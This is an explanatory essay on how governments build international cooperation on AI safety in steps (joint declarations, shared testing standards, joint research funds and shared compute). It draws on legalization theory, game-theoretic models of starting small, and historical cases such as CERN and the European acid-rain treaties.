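# Joint statements, shared safety standards and joint research as steps in international AI cooperation

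## The four steps and what each commits a government to

International cooperation on AI safety is the work governments do together to understand and limit the risks of artificial intelligence, especially those of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some forms of cooperation commit a government to much more than others. Signing a summit declaration takes some of its diplomats' time. If it pays into a shared research fund, it also gives up some say over how the money is spent, because people outside its ministries help choose the projects.

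Governments that do not trust each other enough for a binding treaty have mostly used four forms of cooperation, which analysts often arrange as steps. A joint statement, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, is a text in which governments state aims or principles together without taking on legal duties. A shared safety standard is a written procedure or requirement that more than one country agrees to use for testing, building or managing AI systems. Much of the work towards such standards happens in joint tests, where bodies from several countries evaluate the same AI system and compare methods and results. These bodies are usually AI safety institutes, which are state-backed organisations that test advanced AI and study its risks. Several institutes have formed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and run joint tests through it, according to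 *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

In a joint research programme, funders from more than one country choose and pay for research under common rules. One example is the Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute. The funders may use a common pot that funds the best proposals from any country, or they may contribute equipment, staff or computing time. Shared academic compute is computing capacity that university and public researchers from several countries may use under common allocation rules. An example is EuroHPC, the European body that buys and runs supercomputers for its member states. Operators usually allot AI computing time in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.

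*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they pursue the goals jointly. A joint statement requires only coordination, because each government can decide for itself what to do after signing. Joint research is collaboration from the start. A shared standard involves both, since officials have to write it together but each country can apply it alone.

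### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed three scales that lawyers and political scientists use to compare commitments as different as these.

Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds a state, so that the rules and procedures of international law apply to its conduct. An unconditional duty is the strongest form. Duties with escape clauses are weaker, and promises only to "endeavor" to do something are weaker still. Texts whose signatories expressly deny any intent to be bound rank lowest.

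Precision is how unambiguously a rule defines what a party must do. If a rule is very imprecise, nobody can tell whether a given act complies with it.

Delegation is the authority that states give third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and sometimes make further rules. It ranges from courts that issue binding judgments, at the high end, to forums where states negotiate, at the low end.

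A commitment can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a settlement between the Cold War blocs on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding.

None of the scales measures how much a text demands or how well it works. Abbott and colleagues left both out on purpose, because if compliance were part of the definition, researchers couldn't ask whether legal form improves it. A precise rule can also restrain people less than a vague one. In their example, a sign reading "drive slowly" may slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if drivers would normally do 50. But because there are few international courts, a vague norm leaves interpretation to the states whose conduct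 it is meant to govern.

The statement of intent on AI safety science that accompanied the 2024 Seoul summit, in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, is a good example of how little a joint statement can commit a government to. The signatories "intend to coordinate", and their next steps "may include" sharing information about models "as appropriate" and creating evaluations together "where appropriate", which would be hard to breach. The same passage also mentions joint evaluations, international standards and shared technical resources, so governments were already naming some of the later steps in a joint statement, as things they might do.

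The four steps rank roughly as follows on the three scales. The placements are judgements, since Abbott and colleagues wrote long before any AI summit and warned that such rankings are only indicative.

| | Joint statement | Shared safety standard | Joint research programme | Shared academic compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low | Low, until a law or contract refers to it | Low to medium: anything from a memorandum to a contract for a fixed sum | Low to high: anything from an informal offer of hours to a joint body with a legal charter |
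| Precision | Low | High | High on money and deadlines, low on results | High on hours and eligibility |
| Delegation | Almost none | Low: a technical body drafts, each country applies | Moderate: a panel ranks proposals | Moderate: a committee allots hours |
| What a party must do | Sign, and usually attend the follow-up | Run the agreed tests, or make companies run them | Pay its share and accept the common selection rules | Open machines to foreign users, or help to buy new ones |
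| What it pays | Officials' time | Evaluators' time, computing for tests, companies' compliance costs | Money, or a contribution in kind | Hardware, electricity, hours that its own researchers lose |
| What it reveals | Its stated priorities | Its test methods, and the limits of its evaluators' skill | Its research priorities and some results | Its hardware, and who is working on what |
| How a breach would show | Barely: the text is too vague | Missing or irreproducible test results | A missed payment | Promised hours that users never receive |
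| How it can leave | Stay away from the next meeting, or disown the text | Stop applying it | Decline the next funding round | Withdraw hours not yet allotted; harder for a co-owner |

Abbott and colleagues use a simple high-or-low rating to group technical standards with the Helsinki Final Act, as low in obligation, high in precision and low in delegation. They observe that states sometimes use this form for coordination standards, which each party has reason to follow if it expects the others to. A common plug design is a clear example. Safety tests fit this pattern less well, because a developer whose model might fail has a reason to skip the test even when everyone else runs it, so one shouldn't expect developers to follow safety standards without enforcement. However, World Bank policies become legally binding when the Bank writes them into a loan agreement, and a safety standard can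 become binding in much the same way when a parliament cites it in a statute.

For joint research and computing, the legal text may be modest, but the delegation is real because a panel that picks proposals exercises authority over a government's money. How much authority it has depends partly on the wording of the call for proposals. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precision is a sign of high legalization but may be a sign of low delegation. Funders can keep the power themselves by specifying the research question, whereas a broad call for "work on alignment" leaves the panel a great deal to decide. To limit the discretion of the new International Criminal Court, American negotiators similarly pressed in 1998 for precise definitions of every offence it would try.

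How much a step reveals matters most between rivals, and the parties can adjust it. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the British and American safety institutes promised at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model when they agreed to cooperate. Anyone can check whether one test took place, and testing a public model exposes less than testing a secret one. For the United States and China, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) recommends standards talks that avoid national security and keep largely to the safety of commercial products. This makes taking part less risky, but it also leaves out some of the most dangerous capabilities, a serious omission.

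*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that certain safety advances give little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for the same customers. Its candidates include risk evaluations and some verification methods, which check whether others do what they have promised. The argument covers only some safety research, so the risk that joint research helps a competitor depends largely on which projects the funders pick.

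### Treaties and soft law

A treaty is an agreement by which states intend to bind themselves under international law. A state that breaches a treaty is legally responsible, and the injured state can demand reparation, use any dispute procedure both sides have accepted, and in some cases take proportionate countermeasures. Treaties usually state how a party may leave, and many require a period of notice. According to Abbott and colleagues, most arms control agreements repeat a clause from the 1963 test ban that lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. This clause softens the obligation considerably because the party itself decides whether the condition is met.

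Soft law means written commitments between states that are not legally binding. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) also includes non-binding interpretations of binding rules, and treats soft law as a spectrum that gradually becomes ordinary politics at its weak end. States that want an agreement to be non-binding have to make that clear, because lawyers presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. The parties to the Helsinki Final Act did so by specifying that it did not qualify for registration with the United Nations as a treaty.

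The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is a treaty that links AI governance to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By contrast, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and China's 2024 Shanghai Declaration are not binding safety regulations, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world.

Whether an agreement is legally binding is an imperfect guide to how serious a commitment it is. The United Nations climate convention is a treaty, but it lets parties take their own national priorities and circumstances into account when they act on emissions. Governments have also used non-binding agreements for serious matters. *Collective decision making in international governance* lists Basel III, the framework for global banking regulation that followed the financial crisis, and the Copenhagen and Cancun climate accords.

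Nobody can sue over a broken declaration, so the usual explanation for why governments hesitate to break one is reputation. A government that goes back on its word finds later agreements harder to get, whether or not its word was legally binding. Guzman and Meyer accept this explanation but caution against overstating the effect. A state has thousands of commitments, so its reputation rarely depends on any one of them, and outsiders often cannot tell who broke what. I would add that a text as loose as the Seoul statement may contain nothing definite to break.

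More immediately, a government that abandons a non-binding commitment risks the other side doing the same. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. In 1982 President Reagan's administration said that it had no legal obligation to follow the treaty but would keep to the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Both sides complied for several years, each knowing that if it stopped, the other could too. The case shows that restraint can survive without a binding text, though the limits were unusually precise and the two states watched each other closely.

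A joint statement can also have effects within the countries that sign it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights began as an aspirational document, and a number of countries later wrote it into their constitutions. Few AI declarations will get that far, but a legislator or campaign group can use one to press the minister who signed it. The Seoul signatories also stated an intention to "report progress", so a government with none to report faces some embarrassment at the next meeting, in front of people from whom it will want other things.

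These consequences are real but smaller than those of breaking a treaty. Guzman (2003) describes treaty form, mandatory dispute settlement and monitoring as separate tools, each of which increases what a state loses by violating an agreement. Governments can therefore add credibility in stages, and a large part of the case for starting small is that they give up little in the first stage.

### A common order, with exceptions

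The sequence from statement to standard to research to computing is a common pattern and a proposal, but states do not always follow it. Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, argue that cooperation typically advances through way stations such as non-binding declarations, vague undertakings and agreements among a few states. They also allow for "big bangs", in which states jump from little cooperation to a lot.

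Several plans for AI assume a gradual route. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects joint work among safety institutes to lay the foundations for shared safeguards under an international AI agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States, China and others invest in shared research infrastructure before they conclude a formal agreement. It assumes that each stage will reinforce the next, though nobody has observed this.

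Joint research can also come first. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (2021) recommends large joint research projects partly because a concrete project would force governments to settle their differences over AI policy. The research would then lead to common rules. The Human Genome Project followed roughly this order. The research began in 1990, and the American and British leaders issued their joint statement on open access to the raw data in 2000.

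A commitment also does not necessarily grow stronger once made. Abbott and colleagues describe how governments followed the general ozone convention of 1985 with the far more precise Montreal Protocol two years later. In whaling, the level of legalization stayed about the same for decades, and in monetary affairs it fell when governments gave up fixed exchange rates. Abbott and colleagues declined to predict whether legalization would generally rise or fall.

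The evidence on AI should therefore show whether parties keep their promises at each step and whether those promises change what they do. Compliance with a joint statement may be impossible to judge because the text is too vague to test. Even a perfect record means little if the promise was shallow, meaning the parties would have done the same without it. A missed payment or an undelivered GPU-hour is much easier to see than a breach of a joint statement.

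It is harder to tell whether one step causes the next. A declaration may not have caused the research fund that followed it, since the same ministers' concerns could have led to both. The evidence for a causal link is stronger if the earlier step created a post, budget line or working group that the later one needed. Declarations that were followed by no further steps, and research programmes that governments started without a declaration, are also relevant evidence.

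## Why states start small, and when small steps lead further

Governments that would both gain from an agreement may still fail to reach one, because each fears that the other will take the benefit and not do its part. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) pointed out that many agreements hold even though nobody can enforce them, because a party that cheats loses later bargains. But this only helps if each side believes that the other thinks that far ahead. On a large issue, neither may want to rely on that belief, so Schelling suggested practising on minor issues first.

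He imagined two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays too. Once one has paid, the other can keep its money, so neither wants to go first. If they split the million into many small payments and take turns, each can stop as soon as the other defaults, and neither ever risks more than one small payment.

The last payment is still a problem. Nothing comes after it, so a party that cares only about money won't make it. The other party can foresee this and withhold the second-to-last payment, and in strict logic the same reasoning rules out every earlier payment too. In practice, the arrangement can hold if nobody knows which payment will be the last, or if each side thinks there is a fair chance that the other is honest.

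Small bargains also make it easier to propose large ones. A government that opens negotiations may look eager, and the other side can then demand more. According to Schelling, a history of successful deals protects against this, because each side has reason to expect the other to meet it halfway. He advised adversaries who hope for a large settlement to keep some minor issues open so that they have something to negotiate about.

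Starting small requires a bargain that the parties can divide into steps, and they must be able to see whether each step is carried out. Computing time meets both conditions, since a state can offer a thousand GPU-hours, watch what happens and then offer more. A model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, are poorly suited because a partner that copies them once has them for good. Schelling's example of a promise that nobody can check is a country's undertaking to raise exports "as much as possible". Nobody can check the Seoul signatories' intention to share information "as appropriate" either.

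### Concessions without an agreement

Schelling's small bargains still require negotiation. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, looked for a way to begin when rivals could not negotiate even those. According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a report in Harvard's student newspaper, he told a campus disarmament group that the arms race itself gave some grounds for hope. He reasoned that each great power had organised itself to respond to the other's moves, so it might also respond to conciliatory ones.

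Osgood developed the idea in a 1962 book under the name GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. As Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* summarises it, one side makes small conciliatory moves on its own and announces them in advance. The rival can then compare the initiator's words with its actions. Osgood wanted the moves to vary in kind and the initiator to take larger risks only as the rival reciprocated.

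President Kennedy's conduct in 1963 is the usual example. On 10 June he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and on 5 August the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The sequence fits Osgood's scheme but is weak evidence for it. Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to want one. The announcement may have helped, but the three states might have reached the same treaty without it.

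### What a small step teaches

A small first step can show a state whether its partner is trustworthy only if an untrustworthy partner would handle that step differently. Game theorists studied this problem in the 1990s. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled a long-term partnership in which neither partner knows what kind of partner the other is. They set the stakes jointly, but each decides for itself over time whether to cooperate or betray the other. Watson found an equilibrium in which the partners start small and neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. It is the only equilibrium that meets a strong condition about renegotiation, which roughly requires that the partners would not want to rewrite their plan halfway through.

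Suppose a state thinks there is a 40% chance that its partner is trustworthy. If the state commits everything at once, it gains 10 if the partner cooperates and loses 10 if the partner betrays it. The expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so the state should decline.

Now suppose the state splits the stake into a first step of 1 and a second of 9. If an untrustworthy partner betrays it at the first step, the state loses 1 and stops. If the partner is trustworthy, the state completes both steps and wins the full 10. The expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1, or 3.4, so dealing with the same partner is now well worth it.

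But an untrustworthy partner has little reason to betray at a stake of 1 when it could behave well and betray at 9. If it waits, both kinds of partner behave identically at the first step, so the state still puts the chance that its partner is trustworthy at 40%. The second step is then worth 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 9, or −1.8, so a careful state stops after the first.

The state learns something from the first step only if an untrustworthy partner would betray it then rather than wait for the second. Suppose that betrayal gains the partner whatever the state loses, that the partner gains nothing by behaving well, and that good behaviour is sure to lead to the second step. An untrustworthy partner then prefers to wait whenever the second step is larger than the first. If both steps are 5, a partner with any impatience betrays immediately, and the state's expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5, or 1.

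| Plan | What an untrustworthy partner does | What the state does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at once | Betrays | Commits everything | −2 |
| 1, then 9 | Betrays at step one | Stops if betrayed | 3.4 |
| 1, then 9 | Waits for step two | Stops after step one | 1 |
| 1, then 9 | Waits for step two | Goes on | −0.8 |
| 5, then 5 | Betrays at step one | Stops if betrayed | 1 |

On average, the even split is worth no more than taking the small step and stopping there. But with the even split, two states that both mean well end up cooperating on the whole stake, while a careful state that stops never gets beyond 1. Useful first steps here fall in a narrow range, from 5 to about 6.7. With a smaller step, the state learns nothing about a patient partner, and with a larger one it loses on average. So a small first step is easy to take, but it gives the state little information about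 whether to take the next one.

How quickly partners reveal whether they are trustworthy also depends on the assumptions. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) describes equilibria in which trustworthy and untrustworthy partners quickly become distinguishable, and contrasts them with the outcome that Watson's renegotiation condition selects.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asks how a state can get others to trust it. It can send a costly signal, an act that an untrustworthy state would find too harmful or risky to imitate. Kydd's central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Without that difference, an untrustworthy state would send any signal that a trustworthy one would. Kydd applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the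 end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for a matching cut, a step that a state with aggressive aims would have been reluctant to take.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. Governments may not behave like individual players in a laboratory, however, because cabinets have factions.

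By this reasoning, a joint statement about AI is a poor signal of a government's intentions. Signing requires almost nothing, so a government that plans to ignore the text can sign as readily as one that means to follow it. Other governments would learn much more if it let foreign evaluators test a leading national company's model and publish their findings, or if it paid into a research fund whose grants may go mostly to foreigners.

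*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* presents a model in which leaders who intend to cooperate can reveal this simply by saying so, provided that firms under intense competition make expensive adjustments because they expect cooperation. For AI, this could happen if companies rebuilt their testing procedures in anticipation of a shared standard. A declaration that no company acted on would not have this effect.

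### The objection from shallow agreements

By the mid-1990s, some political scientists and international lawyers had found that states mostly comply with their treaties, even though violators are rarely punished. This seems to support a gradual approach, because it suggests that governments could keep adding commitments without creating ways to enforce them.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with their treaties, but argue that this may only mean the treaties required little. They compare judging cooperation by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect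 to break.

They therefore ask how deep an agreement is, meaning how far it moves states from the course they would otherwise have taken. Nobody can observe that course, so they suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the earlier trend, though they concede that either estimate is crude.

The SALT agreements look shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Both sides kept to SALT II for years without ratification, but this is less impressive if the limits roughly matched their existing plans.

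Downs and colleagues put the Montreal Protocol in the same class, citing economists who argued that it codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Most of the cuts came before ratification. This matters because advocates of the gradual approach often cite the move from the general ozone convention to the protocol. The protocol's greater precision doesn't by itself make it deep. The same doubt applies to the 1985 protocol on sulphur emissions.

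Their theoretical argument concerns the later steps. In their model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100% when they have no agreement. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of complying. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even a threat to end cooperation forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5%, but the pattern gives reason to doubt that good compliance with an easy agreement will carry over to a hard one.

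Trade policy developed in roughly this way. When governments replaced the old trade regime with the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they cut barriers further and made retaliation against violators much easier to authorise, because a losing party could no longer veto it. Climate policy also became more demanding in stages, but with less success. The climate convention of 1992 only encouraged states to limit emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets for developed countries, and its parties also had to negotiate how to deal with non-compliance. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011.

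Downs and colleagues also question whether a first agreement should include everyone. The Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution scheme, won consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution kept increasing. In 1996 they suggested that a regime might do better to admit only states that would seldom need to break its rules, though they said they did not know whether governments had to choose between depth and breadth. In 1998 the same three researchers argued that a small group of the most willing states can set demanding rules, admit others later, and go further than a group that starts broad and shallow.

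The advice suits some parts of AI policy better than others. A few governments with skilled evaluators could agree on serious tests and let other governments join once they can run the tests. But if the worry is a race between the United States and China, a deep agreement without both countries would leave much of the problem unaddressed. A rival may also refuse to join later if it had no part in writing the rules.

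### Replies

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, leading members of the group that Downs and colleagues criticised, argued that states seldom break agreements out of calculated self-interest. More often, they thought, the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to comply, or social and economic conditions have changed in ways it could not control. They favoured responding with consultation, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. They also warned that punishing a minor breach can start a chain of retaliation that does more damage than the breach.

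Vague texts and a lack of capacity could plausibly explain much of what could go wrong among AI safety institutes. An institute that misses a joint test may lack evaluators or computing time, and expelling it would make the shortage worse. These explanations are less convincing when a state can gain by cheating. For example, the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s let states convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers came out at close to 36,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%.

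Both schools cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers as evidence. Between 1954 and 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from about three to thirty times the legal limit. The regime then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. A tank is much easier to inspect than a discharge far out at sea, which supports the emphasis on openness. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator some $20,000. For AI standards, the case suggests writing requirements that an inspector can check and giving somebody the power to keep a non-compliant system off the market.

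Defenders of soft law can also accept that first steps are shallow and still think them worth taking. The examples with stakes of 1 and 9 concern what a state learns about its partner, but a first step may also teach it about the problem. If two institutes test the same model and get different results, they learn something about testing, even if they are no surer of each other's intentions. They would need that knowledge to write a sensible binding standard.

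First steps can also create domestic groups that want the cooperation to continue. Evaluators whose jobs depend on joint tests will argue for more of them, and a company that has paid to meet one standard would rather not have to meet five others. Such groups change how politically difficult the next step is for a government. They can also defend a programme that has stopped being useful, so a programme's survival doesn't prove that it is making progress.

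These replies answer only part of the objection. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but they doubt that it can continue that way once a party could gain a great deal by cheating. Learning and constituencies help governments reach that point. However, goodwill among evaluators is unlikely to stop a frontier AI developer from skipping a safety test when doing so could give it a decisive lead.

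### One step leading to another, or the same goodwill behind both

Growing trust between two governments could explain both an early shallow agreement and a later deep one. In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) examine the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. They argue that accepting inspection was itself an act of trust, which became possible because the Soviet leadership had changed its view of its opponent. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, also describes the end of the Cold War as a process of growing trust. If they are right, trust came before the verified treaty, though earlier summits between Reagan and Gorbachev may have helped to build that trust.

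Causes outside the relationship can have the same effect. Downs and colleagues think that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. A frightening AI incident, for example, could produce a declaration one month and a research fund the next.

A change of government helps show whether an early step led to further cooperation or whether goodwill explains both. Suppose a minister who favours cooperation signs a statement and sets up a joint testing team. If a successor who cares little for either expands the team's work because officials have come to rely on it, the earlier step probably mattered. If the work ends when the minister leaves, it probably depended on goodwill.

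Countries that missed the first step also provide evidence of its effect. The best comparison would be between two governments with similar capacity and similar relations with the host of a summit, one of which missed it for an accidental reason, such as an election that week. If both join the later research programme on the same terms, attending the summit added little. If the government that attended joins sooner or pays more, and can point to contacts or methods it acquired there, the case that the summit made a difference is much stronger. Comparing enthusiastic signatories with states that refused to sign is less useful, because they differed from the start.

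If governments use early steps to test their partners, some partners should fail. There should be cases in which a government withheld data or skipped a joint test and its partners then shared less. If every participant passes and moves on to the next step, the first step probably required too little to show who was reliable. Later commitments should also go deeper than earlier ones and include better ways to check compliance. A series of summit declarations that each require about as much as the last would be weak evidence of testing, because goodwill alone could explain it.

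## Physics, air pollution and medicines: cooperation from 1950 to 2000

Between 1950 and 2000, governments built lasting cooperation in particle physics, air pollution and medicines. All three began with much weaker commitments than they later made, so they offer some evidence on whether early steps lead to stronger commitments. They developed differently. The physicists had money and staff within two years of their first political endorsement, the air pollution treaties grew out of shared measurements, and the medicines regulators wrote common standards without signing a treaty.

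### CERN: a shared laboratory

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs particle accelerators near Geneva. These machines drive particles to very high energies so that physicists can study what happens when they collide with matter. Kowarski (1961), in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, attributes the laboratory to physicists who wanted large accelerators and politicians who wanted joint projects that would make European unity visible. A new accelerator in California had begun to produce discoveries in 1947, and by about 1950 no single European country seemed willing to pay for one that could compete.

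The physicists needed a field that governments would fund and share. Atomic energy attracted public money, but governments wanted to keep it secret. High-energy physics, which studies the smallest constituents of matter, was related closely enough to atomic energy to benefit national programmes, but it avoided most of the secrecy because it was further removed from uranium fission.

The French physicist Louis de Broglie made the first official proposal for a European laboratory in December 1949, according to CERN's timeline. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi brought a resolution to the general conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. It authorised UNESCO's director-general to encourage regional laboratories, find out what they would need and make first estimates of their cost. The resolution did not specify a field of research or commit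 any government to pay for anything.

Pierre Auger, who directed science at UNESCO, used this authority to open a small planning office. Italy, France and Belgium pledged about $10,000 between them. Auger chose his expert advisers himself instead of asking governments to nominate representatives, so the experts had worked out the main aims months before formal negotiations began. In May 1951 they suggested building one accelerator as powerful as any in the world, and a smaller, conventional one that could start work sooner. They also wanted to proceed in stages, starting with a provisional organisation that would spend 12 to 18 months and $200,000 to $250,000 on planning. Every member would be free to use its drawings and estimates.

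Governments began signing the agreement for this provisional body in Geneva on 15 February 1952, and eleven had signed by May. It bound them for eighteen months to contributions that each had chosen. West Germany promised $35,000, Italy $25,000 and Norway at most $5,000. Denmark let the new council use the institute for theoretical physics in Copenhagen instead of giving money. The council's main duty was to draft a convention for a permanent laboratory. Within three months, enough states had ratified the agreement to bring it into force. Kowarski attributes the quick ratification to the small sums required.

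The permanent laboratory was a far larger commitment. The provisional council had started with about 1 million Swiss francs, but its planners expected the laboratory to cost 120 million over seven years, and later raised the estimate to 130 million. According to CERN's archive, nine states signed the convention on 1 July 1953 and three more said they would sign soon.

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1960) required CERN to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or make them generally available. Members could withhold information if they thought sharing it would harm their security. Each member had one vote, which it lost if it fell too far behind with its payments. Members could leave by giving notice once the convention had been in force for seven years, and Yugoslavia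 did so in 1961.

From 1957, contributions were based on national income, averaged over the latest three years for which statistics were available. No state had to pay more than 25% of the basic programme. Under the scale for the first years, Britain and France each paid 23.84%, West Germany 17.70% and Greece 0.97%. If those shares had applied to the whole estimate of 130 million francs, Britain would have paid about 31 million and Greece about 1.3 million. Even the largest contributors therefore gained access to a laboratory worth about four times what they paid, and the smaller members could not have afforded a comparable laboratory of their own.

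The convention came into force on 29 September 1954, after France and West Germany ratified it, according to CERN's *The European Organization for Nuclear Research is born*. It needed seven ratifications, including Switzerland's, from states that together owed at least 75% of the contributions. France and West Germany together owed 41.5%, so the laboratory could not have begun legally without at least one of them.

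CERN's planners spent some 3.7 million francs between May 1952 and September 1954, and builders broke ground on the site in May 1954, when the ratifications might still have failed. By the time CERN legally existed, it had 120 staff. The large accelerator was finished in November 1959.

Kowarski gives three reasons for the speed. The planners set out to build a specific and very ambitious machine, scientists helped design the organisation as well as the equipment, and work began on a modest budget while lawyers were still setting up the permanent organisation. He was one of the planners, so he may overrate their choices. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The United States supported the project, and nobody expected the research to have direct military use. Apart from Yugoslavia, the communist countries of Eastern Europe did not respond to the invitation, so the founders did not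 have to trust a rival. Advocates of a "CERN for AI" cannot count on the same conditions.

The provisional agreement of 1952 clearly contributed to the convention. It paid for the staff, the site studies and the drafting of the treaty that governments signed the following year. It also gave Britain, which was hesitant, time to decide. Britain stayed outside as an observer but gave money, then took a leading part in negotiating the convention and accepted the joint largest share of the costs. It might have joined anyway, but by then it could read detailed plans that did not exist in 1951. The evidence that the UNESCO resolution contributed is weaker. The resolution gave Auger permission to act, but many of the same physicists were behind both the resolution and the laboratory, and they might have found another sponsor.

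### Acid rain: measurement before limits

In the 1960s scientists linked acid lakes in Scandinavia to sulphur from continental Europe. The sulphur came from burning coal and oil, and the wind carried it across borders. The affected countries could do little about the damage alone. Measurement mattered from the beginning because the polluting countries had reason to doubt that they were responsible.

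Western European countries measured the sulphur together between 1972 and 1977 through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 called for a wider monitoring programme, starting with sulphur dioxide, and governments set one up in 1977. The programme, known as EMEP, gathers data from national measuring stations and emission records. International centres use weather models to estimate how much of each country's pollution lands in each of the others. EMEP had centres in both Moscow and Oslo, which made it acceptable on both sides of the Cold War.

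Here, an explicitly non-binding joint statement named a specific piece of work, and governments started it within two years. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2019), whose members also include the United States and Canada, credits the Helsinki conference and the 1972 United Nations environment conference with preparing the way for the air pollution treaty. UNECE runs the treaty's secretariat and has an interest in presenting steady progress, but the Final Act's wording and EMEP's design match closely enough to make the link plausible.

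The treaty, the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, followed in November 1979. According to UNECE, 32 countries signed it. The governments later added eight protocols, separate treaties that bind only the states that ratify them. The dates and duties below come from UNECE's *Updated Handbook for the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015), except for the national ceilings of 1994.

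| Agreement | In force | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Convention, Geneva, 1979 | March 1983 | Exchange data, consult, and "endeavour to limit" air pollution |
| Financing protocol, Geneva, 1984 | January 1988 | Pay a set share of EMEP's yearly costs |
| First sulphur protocol, Helsinki, 1985 | September 1987 | Cut sulphur emissions, or their flow across borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993 |
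| Nitrogen oxides protocol, Sofia, 1988 | February 1991 | Keep emissions from 1995 at or below the level of 1987 or an earlier chosen year |
| Second sulphur protocol, Oslo, 1994 | August 1998 | Stay below a ceiling set for each country |

The convention was weak because polluting countries wanted it to be. Britain, West Germany and other polluters opposed targets for sulphur, according to *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (Byrne, 2015). The governments settled for a text without numerical limits, timetables or enforcement and, according to a footnote, without a rule on liability for damage. But the parties did have to exchange emissions data, and the convention made EMEP's steering body one of its own institutions.

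Money for the monitoring soon became a problem. The United Nations Environment Programme had been paying part of the cost but was due to stop at the end of 1984, and voluntary payments were too small to cover the work. The 1984 protocol made contributions compulsory for parties within the monitored area, while the United States and Canada, which were outside it, could pay what they chose. States could pay in convertible or non-convertible currency or in kind, which suited communist governments short of dollars. The protocol took more than three years to come into force, and until then EMEP relied on voluntary payments. Governments agreed to this modest treaty to fund research a year before they adopted their first binding limit on emissions.

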